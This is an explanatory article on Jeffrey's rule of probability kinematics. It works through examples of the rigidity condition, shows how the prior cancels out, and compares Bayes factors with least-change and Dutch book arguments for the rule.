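# Jeffrey's rule and why it replaces the old probability of the changed proposition

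## What is Jeffrey's rule, and what problem was it made to solve?

Jeffrey's rule is a method for revising degrees of belief when new evidence makes some propositions more or less probable without making any of them certain. It is named after the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1926–2002), who called it probability kinematics; other writers call it Jeffrey conditionalization. The rule belongs to Bayesian epistemology, which studies how a reasonable person's degrees of belief should change. The standard Bayesian method covers evidence that makes a proposition certain. Jeffrey wanted a method for more ordinary evidence, such as a glimpse in bad light or a half-familiar voice.

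### Degrees of belief and conditionalization

A degree of belief, or credence, is how probable a person takes a proposition to be, as a number from 0 to 1. Before a roll of a fair die, a sensible degree of belief that it will show a six is 1/6. A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. For the die, "the number is even" and "the number is odd" form a partition, but "the number is even" and "the number is above three" do not, because a four makes both true.

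The conditional probability of A given E, written P(A | E), is the probability that A and E are both true divided by the probability of E. The probability of rolling a six with a fair die, given an even number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Conditionalization is the rule that someone who learns E for certain should adopt the old probability of A given E as the new probability of A. A player who learns only that the die landed on an even number therefore raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Bayesians call the probabilities before a revision the prior and those after it the posterior. Below, P stands for the prior and Q for the posterior, so conditionalization on E is Q(A) = P(A | E).

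The odds on a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. The odds on a six are 1/5 before the player hears "even" and 1/2 afterwards. Dividing the new odds by the old odds gives the Bayes factor, here 2.5, which measures how strongly the evidence itself favours the proposition.

Conditionalization requires that a person become certain of a proposition and that nothing else they learned affect the probability being updated. *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*, a section in the first chapter of an online textbook by Jeffrey, illustrates the second requirement with a bag of jelly beans. Half of the green beans are lime and half are mint. Someone draws a bean, sees that it is green, and is now certain of that. If "the bean is green" is the only relevant thing they learned, their probability for mint should be 1/2. But they also saw the shade, and may know that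 among beans of exactly this shade mint is twice as common as lime. In that case the probability should be 2/3. If they had instead received a telegram from a reliable source with the single word "Green", 1/2 would have been correct.

The telegram, unlike the glance, leaves every probability conditional on "green" unchanged. Jeffrey called this property rigidity, meaning that Q(A | E) = P(A | E) for every proposition A. Certainty about E and rigidity with respect to E are together equivalent to conditionalization on E, but certainty alone is not enough.

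### Evidence that makes nothing certain

In Jeffrey's best-known example, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), someone inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight. Beforehand, this person gives probability .3 to green, .3 to blue and .4 to violet. The cloth looks green, but in that light it could be blue, and there is a faint chance that it is violet. After the inspection, the probabilities are .7, .25 and .05.

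Conditionalization doesn't help here because none of the three colours has become certain. The proposition that the cloth is green, blue or violet has probability 1, but it already did before anyone lit the candle, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing.

Jeffrey argued in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983) that even a more careful description of the experience need not supply the missing proposition. He used an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. Someone is about to play a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. The listener is sure that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a probability of about .5. Soon after the voice begins, the listener is about .9 sure that it is Gielgud's. Definite features of the sound caused and justified this change, but the listener cannot put them into a sentence. The correct sentence would be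 immensely long, and the listener would not recognise it even if somebody else wrote it down. Jeffrey thought the same was true of most recognition, such as recognising a friend's handwriting or a familiar food by its smell.

This argument concerns what people can formulate, so it does not prove that no such sentence exists. An acoustic engineer might get some way towards writing one. But listeners can condition only on a proposition that they have and that they gave some probability before the record began, and few people have prior probabilities for the exact timbres of an actor's voice. Jeffrey added that this inability is not irrational, and that a person who cannot say what gave the voice away may still have had good reason to be pretty sure it was Gielgud.

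A defender of conditionalization might reply that the listener conditionalizes on a proposition about their own mind, such as "it sounds to me like Gielgud". Rescorla's *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* gives two reasons to doubt this reply, though in the course of a different argument. First, people are arguably fallible about their own present mental states too. Second, the evidence that scientists and statisticians use in Bayesian calculations concerns instrument readings and fossils, and hardly ever how things seem to the observer.

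Another fallback is to condition on the strongest proposition that the experience did make certain, however weak it is. Rescorla gives an example in which this goes wrong. A vase in dim light has prior probability 1/4 of being blue, 1/4 of being green and 1/2 of being neither. Let A be the proposition that the vase is green and that a fair coin, tossed elsewhere, landed heads. A has probability 1/2 if the vase is green and 0 otherwise. A look at the vase then rules out "neither" and leaves blue at 1/100 and green at 99/100. The strongest new certainty is "blue or green". Conditionalizing on it gives A a probability of 1/4, but it also puts blue and green at 1/2 each, which contradicts the probabilities that the look produced. The sensible value for A is half of 99/100, or 99/200.

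The mistake is to treat the new certainty as the only change. Probability also moved from blue to green, and the certainty that the vase was one or the other did not cause that movement. Rescorla therefore restricts conditionalization to changes caused entirely by the new certainty.

### The rule and the condition behind it

Jeffrey's rule starts from a partition E1, E2, …, En to whose members the evidence directly gives new probabilities. These members are the changed propositions, and their new probabilities are the input. For any other proposition A, the new probability is

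Q(A) = P(A | E1) × Q(E1) + P(A | E2) × Q(E2) + … + P(A | En) × Q(En).

Each term in Jeffrey's rule multiplies an old conditional probability by a new probability from the input. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) describes the result as a weighted mixture of ordinary updates. It is the average of what conditionalization would give if E1 were certain, if E2 were certain, and so on, with the input probabilities as weights. Each member of the partition must start with a probability above zero, since otherwise the old conditional probability is undefined.

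The derivation takes two steps. The law of total probability holds within any one coherent set of probabilities, so it holds within the new set:

Q(A) = Q(A | E1) × Q(E1) + … + Q(A | En) × Q(En).

This equation contains only new probabilities, so it needs a further condition, rigidity, to connect them to the old ones. If the evidence changes only the probabilities of the members of the partition, and not what each member implies about everything else, then Q(A | Ei) = P(A | Ei) for every member. Substituting the old conditional probabilities for the new ones in the equation gives Jeffrey's rule.

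The rule also implies rigidity. If we apply it to the compound proposition "A and E1", every term after the first vanishes, because "A and E1" has probability zero given any other member of the partition. This leaves Q(A and E1) = P(A | E1) × Q(E1), and dividing by Q(E1) gives Q(A | E1) = P(A | E1), the rigidity condition for E1. So a person whose beliefs are coherent before and after has followed the rule on a given partition exactly when rigidity holds on that partition. For this reason Jeffrey saw no general question of justifying the rule. It is correct where rigidity holds and incorrect where it fails, and he held the same view of conditionalization.

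Conditionalization is the extreme case of Jeffrey's rule in which the evidence makes one member of the partition, E1, certain. Then Q(E1) = 1 and every other member gets probability 0, so only the first term of the sum remains and the rule becomes Q(A) = P(A | E1).

### The cloth worked through

Suppose the person with the candle is a shopkeeper who wants to know whether the cloth will sell the next day. The chance of a sale is .4 if the cloth is green, .4 if it is blue and .8 if it is violet. The candlelight gives evidence about the colour but about nothing else that affects a sale, so these three probabilities stay the same.

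| Colour | Old probability | New probability | Chance of sale given colour | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | .30 | .70 | .40 | .12 | .28 |
| Blue | .30 | .25 | .40 | .12 | .10 |
| Violet | .40 | .05 | .80 | .32 | .04 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | .56 | .42 |

The chance of a sale falls from .56 to .42 because violet cloth sells best and the cloth is now less likely to be violet. Green and blue cloth sell equally well, so the shift between those two colours doesn't affect the result. The calculation uses the new colour probabilities and the old chance of a sale for each colour, but not the old colour probabilities of .3, .3 and .4.

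Rigidity keeps conditional probabilities fixed in one direction only. The probability of a sale given violet is .8 before and after the look, but the probability of violet given a sale falls. Before the look it was .32 divided by .56, or about .57, so a shopkeeper who had heard only that the cloth had sold would have guessed violet. After the look it is .04 divided by .42, or just under .10.

Rigidity is also an assumption about this particular look at the cloth by candlelight. If the light had shown a moth hole as well as a colour, the conditional probability of .4 for green cloth would no longer hold, and the rule with this partition would give the wrong answer.

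The record works in the same way. Jeffrey took as his further proposition that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thought this probable if the reader was Olivier and improbable if he was Gielgud, say .9 and .1 for illustration, and nothing in the sound of the voice changed either opinion. Before the record played, the probability that the reader loved Leigh was .5. The listener now gives Olivier .1 and Gielgud .9, so the probability is .1 × .9 + .9 × .1, or .18. It changed only because the listener's opinion about whose voice it was changed.

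A member of the partition can contain several possibilities, and Jeffrey's rule then determines how its new probability is divided among them. Jacobs takes an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in which an agent glimpses an object in a dimly lit room. Before the glimpse, the agent gave probability 1/5 each to red, blue and green, and 2/5 to yellow. The object looked dark, so the agent now gives .7 to "green or blue" and .3 to "red or yellow". Green and blue were equally probable before, so they get .35 each. Yellow was twice as probable as red, so it gets .2 and red gets .1. Rigidity means that the ratios between probabilities within any one member of the partition stay the same.

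The choice of partition therefore matters, because too fine a partition makes the rule useless. Jeffrey pointed out that in a finite case rigidity always holds for the finest possible partition. The shopkeeper could divide the possibilities into six, from "green and sells" to "violet and does not sell", and assign each a new probability directly. The rule would then apply, but it would only return the six numbers the shopkeeper had just assigned. Jeffrey called this starting over from scratch. The rule saves work only when the evidence bears on a few broad propositions and the other new probabilities can be calculated from the old conditional ones.

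### Where the rule came from

The Oxford astronomer William Donkin argued for the idea behind Jeffrey's rule in 1851. If new information changes the probabilities of some of a set of exclusive hypotheses, and has no other bearing on the rest, then the rest keep their old ratios to one another. William Whitworth set a problem on this principle in his textbook *Choice and Chance*. Three competitors in a race, A, B and C, have chances of 2/11, 4/11 and 5/11, and then news raises A's chance to 1/2. B and C share the other half in their old ratio of four to five, which gives B 2/9 and C 5/18. This is Jeffrey's rule with the partition "A wins" and "A does not win". Jeffrey worked out the general method in his doctoral thesis of 1957 and made it widely known through *The Logic of Decision*, whose eleventh chapter, "Probability Kinematics", opens with a section on the limits of conditionalization.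 In physics, kinematics describes motion without asking what forces produce it. The rule likewise describes how a change in a few probabilities carries over to the others, whatever caused the change.

Jeffrey's method rested on his rejection of the philosopher C. I. Lewis's view that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. He came to call his position radical probabilism. It holds that evidence rarely makes anything certain, and that a person can reason well with probabilities that rest on no certainties. Jeffrey found a predecessor in Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s had raised the case of someone who seems to perceive or remember something but is not sure. Ramsey used this case against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that a rational degree of belief in a proposition depends on how it is related to things known for certain. Ramsey thought that an unsure perception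 already gives some ground for belief.

One can accept the rule without accepting all of this view. Jeffrey allowed that conditionalization is sometimes appropriate. Rescorla agrees that cases of new certainty are often idealized, but he defends studying them because researchers in statistics, economics, robotics and cognitive science have made good use of models in which the evidence becomes certain.

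## What happens to the old probability of the changed proposition?

The old probability of a changed proposition cancels out of Jeffrey's rule. Applying the rule takes only the new probabilities on the partition and the old probabilities conditional on its members. In an example from *Changing your Mind; Conditioning*, Jane Doe, a pathologist, examines tissue from a pancreatic tumour and is sure that exactly one of three diagnoses is correct. After looking at the slide, she gives probability 1/3 to islet cell carcinoma, 1/6 to ductal cell carcinoma and 1/2 to a benign tumour. She puts the chance of surviving five years at .4, .6 and .9 for the three diagnoses, and the slide doesn't change these conditional probabilities. Her new probability of survival is .4 × 1/3 + .6 × 1/6 + .9 × 1/2, or about .683. Jeffrey doesn't state how probable she thought each diagnosis before she looked, and the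 calculation doesn't use those numbers.

### The cancellation step by step

Each term in Jeffrey's rule has the form P(A | E) × Q(E). Writing out the conditional probability gives

P(A | E) × Q(E) = [P(A and E) ÷ P(E)] × Q(E).

The joint probability P(A and E) equals P(A | E) × P(E), so it already contains P(E) as a factor. Dividing by P(E) removes that factor, and multiplying by Q(E) puts the new probability in its place. These steps also rescale the old probabilities of all the possibilities inside E, which add up to P(E). After the division they add up to 1, and after the multiplication they add up to Q(E).

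Suppose a gardener wonders whether there was a frost overnight. She gives frost a probability of .2. She thinks her seedlings have a .75 chance of being dead if there was a frost and a .1 chance if there wasn't. Through the window she sees something pale on the lawn, which could be frost or moonlight, and her probability of frost rises to .7. Her neighbour agrees with her about both of the seedlings' chances, but he heard a gloomier forecast and started with a probability of .6 for frost. He looks out of his own window and also ends up at .7.

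| Possibility | Gardener, old | Neighbour, old | Both, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, seedlings dead | .15 | .45 | .525 |
| Frost, seedlings alive | .05 | .15 | .175 |
| No frost, seedlings dead | .08 | .04 | .030 |
| No frost, seedlings alive | .72 | .36 | .270 |
| Total for frost | .20 | .60 | .700 |
| Total for dead seedlings | .23 | .49 | .555 |

For the first cell, the gardener divides .15 by .2, which gives .75, and multiplies by .7 to get .525. The neighbour divides .45 by .6, which also gives .75, so he gets .525 too. Their results also match in the other three cells. Before they looked, the gardener thought the seedlings had probably survived and the neighbour thought the chances were about even. Afterwards they agree about the frost, the seedlings and every combination of the two.

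This holds for any two people who have the same probabilities conditional on each member of the partition and adopt the same new probabilities for the members, however much their old probabilities for the members differed. A third neighbour with the same conditional probabilities, who had thought frost a one-in-a-million chance and now gave it .7, would have the same last column.

### What is left of the prior

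The prior still determines how each member's new probability divides among the possibilities inside it, as with the colours in the dimly lit room. In all three columns of the table, dead seedlings are three times as probable as live ones if there was a frost, and one-ninth as probable if there wasn't. Within each member, the rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number, Q(E) ÷ P(E), so their ratio doesn't change.

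Ratios between possibilities in different members do change. The gardener at first thought "frost and dead" 1.875 times as probable as "no frost and dead", but now thinks it 17.5 times as probable.

The person's priors on other propositions also still affect the result, because they helped to determine the conditional probabilities. Suppose two doctors agree that nine in ten people with measles have a rash, and that one in ten of the other patients they see has one. The first doctor gives a child a .1 probability of having measles, and the second gives the same child .5. Both then see the child in bad light and become .7 sure that there is a rash.

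The first doctor's old probability of a rash was .18 and the second's was .5. The revision replaces both with the same new probability, so the doctors now agree about the rash. They still disagree about measles. Because they began with different opinions about measles, the probability of measles given a rash is .5 for the first doctor and .9 for the second. After the revision, the first doctor's probability of measles is about .35 and the second's is .66.

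The doctors' case also shows which conditional probabilities two people must share to end up with identical beliefs. The doctors agreed on the probability of a rash given measles. That isn't enough, because the rule uses the probability of measles given a rash, which by Bayes' theorem also depends on the prior for measles. The gardener and her neighbour agreed on the probability of dead seedlings given frost, which is the conditional probability that the rule uses in their case.

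One shared input therefore need not bring people's opinions closer on other matters. The philosopher Simon Huttegger studied what happens over a long series of revisions. For ordinary conditionalization, a theorem by the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives conditions under which people's opinions come closer and stay close. Huttegger extended the result to "hard" Jeffrey shifts, in which the evidence is uncertain but fixes the new probabilities on the partition whatever a person believed before. The result does not hold in general for "soft" shifts, in which the evidence fixes only the factor by which each person multiplies their old odds.

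### What one new probability implies about the evidence

The gardener and her neighbour both finished at .7, but her probability rose much more. The Bayes factor, the new odds divided by the old odds, measures the change. A probability of .7 means odds of .7 ÷ .3, or 2.33. The gardener's old odds on frost were .25, so her Bayes factor is 9.33. The neighbour's old odds were 1.5, so his is 1.56. If they both responded sensibly, what she saw gave her much stronger evidence of frost than what he saw gave him.

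Here is the same calculation for four people who all adopt .7 as their new probability for some proposition E.

| Old probability of E | Old odds | New odds | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | .11 | 2.33 | 21 |
| .5 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| .7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1 |
| .9 | 9 | 2.33 | .26 |

The evidence favoured E strongly for the person who began at .1 and weakly for the person who began at .5. The person who began at .9 has become less confident, so the evidence must have counted against E, by a factor of nearly four. The input .7 is the same in every row, so we can't tell from it which of these happened. For the neighbour who started at one in a million, a new value of .7 would imply a Bayes factor of about 2.3 million, which is very large for evidence like a pale patch on a lawn. The rule would still return the same answer for the seedlings.

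Nothing changes in the third row. Jacobs observes that, under Jeffrey's rule, someone who updates with what they already believe learns nothing. So the input that leaves beliefs unchanged differs from person to person. In the rival method of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence, that input is a factor of 1 for everybody. Jacobs suggests thinking of Jeffrey's rule as a way to correct a belief and of Pearl's as a way to improve one. "Correct" fits the table, where the new value replaces the old one whether it is higher or lower.

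The same glimpse can have different Bayes factors for different people, however. In *Bayes factors*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines several people glancing at a tablecloth in a dimly lit room. It seems to be blue, or maybe green. Someone with no other relevant information might raise their probability for blue from .2 to .6, a Bayes factor of 6 (Schwarz's post gives 8 by mistake). Someone taking a fifth look in the same light might stay a little above .6, a factor of 1. The factor is also 1 for someone who has already seen the cloth look green in daylight and stays well below .1. Someone who suspects that the lamp makes green things look blue and blue things look green might drop from .2 to .1, a factor of about .44.

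The first two people had old probabilities of about .2 and .6, and both have new probabilities of about .6. They had the same glimpse, and neither made a mistake. The person on the fifth look had already taken into account what that light can show, so another look added almost nothing. A Bayes factor therefore measures the strength of evidence relative to what someone already knows. This is also why equal new probabilities are not always suspicious when the old ones differ.

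### The rule in terms of ratios

The rule can also be written with the old probability of E on display. In the gardener's table, the new value of each cell is the old value times Q(E) ÷ P(E) for its member. She multiplies both frost cells by .7 ÷ .2, or 3.5, and both no-frost cells by .3 ÷ .8, or .375. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the ratio of new to old probability a relevance quotient. Jeffrey noted, as the mathematician Carl Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, recounts, that if R1 stands for Q(E1) ÷ P(E1), and so on, the rule becomes

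Q(A) = R1 × P(A and E1) + … + Rn × P(A and En).

The old probability of E1 is both the denominator of R1 and a factor of P(A and E1), so it cancels as before.

Leaving out the division is an easy mistake. Suppose the gardener multiplied her old frost cells by .7 and her old no-frost cells by .3, then rescaled everything to add up to 1. Frost would get .14 and no frost .24, which after rescaling gives frost a probability of about .37. That figure still depends on her old probability of .2. The calculation is wrong if .7 is her new probability of frost, though it would be right if the evidence favoured frost by seven to three and she wanted to combine that evidence with her forecast.

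The Bayes factor for E against another member of the partition is the relevance quotient for E divided by the relevance quotient for the other member. For the gardener, 3.5 ÷ .375 gives the 9.33 found earlier. In Jeffrey's candlelight example the quotients are 7/3 for green, 5/6 for blue and 1/8 for violet, so the Bayes factors from the look are 2.8 for green against blue and about 18.7 for green against violet.

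Wagner points out that the quotient of new to old probability has a drawback as a measure of evidence, because its possible values depend on the old probability. A proposition with an old probability above 1/2 cannot double in probability, whatever the evidence. A Bayes factor, however, can take any positive value for any old probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Diaconis and Zabell gave Jeffrey's rule a likelihood-ratio form in *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982). A likelihood ratio is the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome, and here the distributions are one person's new and old beliefs. A change of belief follows Jeffrey's rule on a partition exactly when the ratio of new to old probability is the same for every possibility within each member of the partition.

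One direction of the proof is clear from the table, where the rule multiplies both cells of a member by the same number. For the other direction, suppose the ratio of new to old probability is the same number r for every possibility in E. Then Q(E) = r × P(E), so r is Q(E) ÷ P(E), and likewise Q(A and E) = r × P(A and E). When we divide Q(A and E) by Q(E), r cancels and leaves Q(A | E) = P(A | E), which is rigidity.

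This form lets us work backwards from a person's old and new beliefs to the partition. For the object in the dimly lit room from the previous section, red went from .2 to .1 and yellow from .4 to .2, a ratio of .5 for both. Green and blue each went from .2 to .35, a ratio of 1.75. Grouping the colours by ratio recovers "red or yellow" and "green or blue", even if we were never told the input. This method always finds the coarsest partition on which the rule describes the change. If two members of the original partition have the same ratio, it merges them, and the merged partition works just as well.

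If someone becomes certain of X and conditionalizes on it, the ratio of new to old probability for each possibility is the probability of X given that possibility, divided by the old probability of X. A possibility therefore gains probability if it made X more likely than X was overall, and loses probability if it made X less likely. A change that follows Jeffrey's rule has the same pattern as conditionalization on a proposition X whose probability is the same under every possibility within a member of the partition and varies only between members. The frost example fits this if, given whether there was a frost, whatever the gardener saw was equally likely with dead seedlings as with live ones.

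*AlphaFold's Bayesian Roots in Probability Kinematics* (2025) uses the ratio form, under the name "reference ratio", in its account of the first version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein chain can twist at many points, and a list of angles describes its shape. The prior is a probability density over all these angles. The angles determine other quantities, such as the distance between two parts of the chain, but many different sets of angles can give the same distance. When new evidence supplies a probability density for the distances, the rule multiplies the prior density of each shape by the ratio of the new density of its distances to their old density. As in the frost example, the division by the old density is needed because the prior makes some distances more probable than others, and without the division that difference would carry over into the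 result.

### When the old probability is zero

The cancellation divides P(E) by itself, so it works for any positive P(E) and fails at zero. Suppose the shopkeeper had been certain that the cloth was not red, and now gives red a probability of .2. There is no old probability of a sale given red to carry over, and the ratio of red's new probability to its old one is undefined. The rule does not determine how likely a sale is if the cloth is red, so the shopkeeper has to decide that afresh.

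The opposite change, from a positive probability to zero, causes no trouble. The member's ratio is 0, so every possibility inside it gets probability zero. But the person then has no conditional probabilities on that member, so a later revision by the same rule can't make its probability positive again. A member that had probability zero and keeps it can be left out of the sum.

### The rule starts from the new probability

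The old probability of frost can still bear on what the new one should be. Jeffrey's rule gives the other probabilities only once the new ones on the partition are settled, and the old probability may have helped to settle them. In Wagner's description, the person first assesses the new probabilities of the partition on all the evidence, old and new, then judges that the conditional probabilities are unchanged, and only then applies the formula. Carnap had argued in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a new probability depends on the latest observation and also on everything that went into the probability it replaces.

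An example in Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Jeffrey Pooling* shows the two steps separately. Someone who gives a proposition 40 per cent reads a columnist who gives it 80. The reader combines the two figures into one, then uses Jeffrey's rule to update other opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue against simple averaging, but it makes the arithmetic easy. A reader who began at 40 would get 60, and one who began at 20 would get 50. The old probability affects the new one, but the rule then uses only the new figure for that proposition.

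The gardener's .7 can be read in two ways for the same reason. If it already takes account of both the forecast and the pale lawn, she loses nothing when the .2 cancels. If it is the probability that someone who had heard no forecast would assign after seeing the lawn, applying the rule discards the forecast. The formula gives .555 for dead seedlings in both cases.

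## Do the arguments for the rule also justify the new probability?

No argument for Jeffrey's rule settles which reading of the gardener's .7 is correct. Defenders of the rule have appealed to coherence, changing one's mind as little as possible, bets that guarantee a loss, axioms and accuracy. All of these arguments start from the new probabilities on the partition and concern how the other probabilities should change.

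### Coherence

The most basic defence of the rule is its equivalence to rigidity, a theorem that Jeffrey labelled (K). If a person's beliefs are coherent before and after a revision, the revision follows the rule on a partition exactly when rigidity holds for that partition.

Rigidity and the new values together fix the gardener's probability for dead seedlings. With frost at .7 and her conditional probabilities still at .75 and .1, any figure other than .555 would make her new beliefs contradict one another.

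The same is true of any other new value. If the gardener's new probability for frost were .05, her probability of dead seedlings would have to be about .13, and if it were .99, about .74. The theorem holds just as well for a .99 she reached in a panic as for a .7 she reached by looking carefully. It requires only that her old beliefs and her new beliefs each form a coherent set. Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2021), in *Coherently updating degrees of belief*, a study of how to weigh forensic evidence, point out that coherence at one time implies nothing about how a person should change their beliefs when new evidence arrives.

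### Least change

Another argument recommends the new beliefs that differ least from the old ones among all those that respect the input. This requires a measure of difference. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

D(Q, P) = Q(s1) × ln(Q(s1) ÷ P(s1)) + … + Q(sn) × ln(Q(sn) ÷ P(sn)).

Here s1 to sn are the separate possibilities and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if no probability has changed and positive otherwise. Total variation, a simpler measure, is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any single proposition. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of s1 to sn.

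The table compares two ways for the gardener to raise her probability of frost from .2 to .7. The first is Jeffrey's rule. In the second, she adds .25 to the probability of each possibility with frost and subtracts .42 from each of the others, stopping at zero.

| | Old | Jeffrey's rule | Equal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, seedlings dead | .15 | .525 | .40 |
| Frost, seedlings alive | .05 | .175 | .30 |
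| No frost, seedlings dead | .08 | .030 | 0 |
| No frost, seedlings alive | .72 | .270 | .30 |
| Total for dead seedlings | .23 | .555 | .40 |
| Divergence from old beliefs | 0 | .583 | .667 |
| Total variation from old beliefs | 0 | .5 | .5 |

Jeffrey's rule gives a smaller divergence than any other revision that puts frost at .7. The divergence is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the old and new probabilities of the partition members, and here it is .7 × ln(.7 ÷ .2) + .3 × ln(.3 ÷ .8), or .583. The second measures how far the conditional probabilities within each member have moved. It is zero if they haven't moved, which is rigidity, and positive otherwise. Every revision to .7 includes the same first part, so the total is smallest when the second part is zero, as it is under Jeffrey's rule.

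Total variation gives a weaker result, because by this measure Jeffrey's rule is only one of many closest revisions. The probability of frost changes by .5, so no revision to .7 can have a total variation below .5. Jeffrey's rule reaches that minimum, but so do equal shifts and many other revisions.

The divergence of .583 depends only on the input and the old probability of frost. For the imaginary neighbour who began at one in a million, the closest revision to .7 has a divergence of 9.06. That is a huge change, but it is still the smallest one that gets him to .7. If we drop the requirement that frost should have probability .7, the closest beliefs to the gardener's old beliefs are the old beliefs themselves, at a distance of zero. So least change by itself would leave her at .2, and it can support a change only when something else has already fixed the new value.

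Jeffrey warned against treating these results as a justification even of the rest of the rule. He thought they show only that we have found good measures of closeness, since the rule was already known to be equivalent to rigidity. Least change does derive rigidity, which the theorem does not, but only because the new values on the partition are the only requirement. If the candlelight also shows a moth hole, the shopkeeper must add a requirement about the hole, and can know to do so only by first noticing that rigidity fails.

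Jeffrey did see a use for least change when no convenient partition exists. Suppose a voter gives three candidates probabilities of .1, .5 and .4 of winning, and then learns only that the first is at least as likely to win as the second. The divergence as defined above is smallest when the new probabilities are about .26, .26 and .47. If we swap the old and new probabilities in the formula, it is smallest at .3, .3 and .4. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) shows that, within the family of distances it studies, only the swapped version never changes the probabilities of possibilities outside the two events being compared. Both versions give Jeffrey's rule when the input is a set of new probabilities on a partition. With other inputs the result can depend on the measure, and the aim of staying close to the old probabilities does not by itself determine which measure to use.

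The physicists Bai, Buscemi and Scarani extend the argument in *Quantum Bayes' rule and Petz transpose map from the minimum change principle* (2024). They consider a hidden cause and an observation that depends on it, and look for the joint distribution closest to the old one that gives the observation its new probabilities. For several measures of difference, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the answer is Jeffrey's rule. The probabilities of the cause given each observation are the same whatever the observation's new probabilities are. In the gardener's case, the minimisation would return the same .75 and .1 if frost had gone to .05, so it can't be a reason for choosing one new value over another. In the quantum version, the paper's main subject, the answer sometimes does depend on the new information.

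Pinzón and Palamidessi's (2025) *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* concerns a different distance, the one between the input and what a person's beliefs predict. Suppose the first doctor in the measles example, who put measles at .1 and a rash at .18, has the same estimates for all the patients in a town. A large survey finds that 70 per cent of them have a rash. With .7 as the input, Jeffrey's rule again raises her estimate for measles to about .35, and she now predicts that about 38 per cent of the patients have a rash. The divergence between the survey and her prediction falls from .65 to .21. Pinzón and Palamidessi prove that such an update never increases this divergence. If she repeats the update with the same survey, her estimate for measles approaches .75, the value at which she would predict exactly 70 per cent.

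Jacobs proved this first, with a longer proof, in *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021). In one of his examples the divergence falls from 1.336 to 1.087. He also showed that Pearl's method does not always reduce the divergence, though it does always increase the probability that a person's beliefs give, on average, to the evidence.

The doctor has a clear reason to drop the old figure of 18 per cent, because it was a prediction and the 70 per cent is a count. But that reason comes from the survey, not from the arguments for the rule. If the survey had covered the wrong town, repeated steps would still take her estimate to .75.

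Ordinary Bayesian updating has the same limit. According to *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026), multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling is the only procedure that loses no information, by measures that the economist Arnold Zellner proposed. This result takes the prior and the likelihood as given, so it doesn't justify either of them.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. David Lewis used one to defend conditionalization, and Armendt extended the method to Jeffrey's rule in *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980).

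Suppose the gardener violates rigidity by adopting a policy of lowering her probability of dead seedlings given frost from .75 to .55, whatever she sees on the lawn. A bookie knows this policy but otherwise knows no more than she does. Before she looks out of the window, he sells her a £75 ticket that pays £100 if there was a frost and the seedlings are dead, nothing if there was a frost and they are alive, and £75 if there was no frost. The price is fair by her old probabilities, since .15 × 100 + .8 × 75 = 75. He also sells her a £2 side bet that pays £10 if there was a frost, which is fair too because she gives frost a probability of .2.

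After she has looked, he buys a similar ticket from her for £55. It pays him £100 if there was a frost and the seedlings are dead, nothing if there was a frost and they are alive, and £55 if there was no frost. She considers this price fair because her probability of dead seedlings given frost is now .55. Her gains and losses in pounds are as follows.

| | Frost, dead | Frost, alive | No frost |
|---|---|---|---|
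| First ticket, bought for £75 | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Side bet, bought for £2 | +8 | +8 | −2 |
| Second ticket, sold for £55 | −45 | +55 | 0 |
| Total | −12 | −12 | −2 |

She loses £12 if there was a frost and £2 if there wasn't. Her new probability of frost doesn't appear in the calculation. The second ticket refunds its price if there was no frost, so £55 is fair by her new beliefs whether she now gives frost .7 or .05. If she had kept the conditional probability at .75, then whatever her new probability of frost, she would have wanted £75 for the second ticket and the bookie could not have exploited her.

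Other policies are harder to exploit. The gardener might lower the conditional probability when frost becomes more probable and raise it when frost becomes less probable, so the bookie doesn't know beforehand which way to bet. Armendt's solution is a first ticket that refunds its price unless there was a frost and her new probability of frost falls in the range where she will lower the conditional probability. This works only if her old probability of dead seedlings given frost stays the same when she also conditions on her new probability of frost falling in that range.

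This condition is reasonable for the seedlings, since their survival doesn't depend on the gardener's opinions, but it fails for some other propositions, such as that she will telephone her neighbour about the frost. Given a frost, she is more likely to call if she becomes confident that there was one. So she should change her probability of a call given frost once she knows how confident she is, and she can do this without risking a sure loss. The argument also assumes that she and the bookie know in advance which partition the evidence will affect.

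Conversely, the philosopher Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no bookie can make such a book against someone who follows Jeffrey's rule. Trpin (2019) accepts both results in *Jeffrey Conditionalization* but denies that avoiding sure loss fully justifies the rule, because some sequences of uncertain evidence lead people who follow it towards a false hypothesis.

Betting arguments do put one limit on the new values. If the bookie knew that the gardener would end up at .7 whatever she saw, he could pay her £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if there was a frost, then sell it back to her for £70. To avoid such a sure loss, her old probability must be the average of the new ones she might come to have, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. If she expects to end up at .7 with probability 1/4, her other possible new values must average about .03. This condition limits her possible new values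 as a group, but it doesn't determine whether .7 is the right response to the pale patch she has actually seen.

### The axiomatic argument

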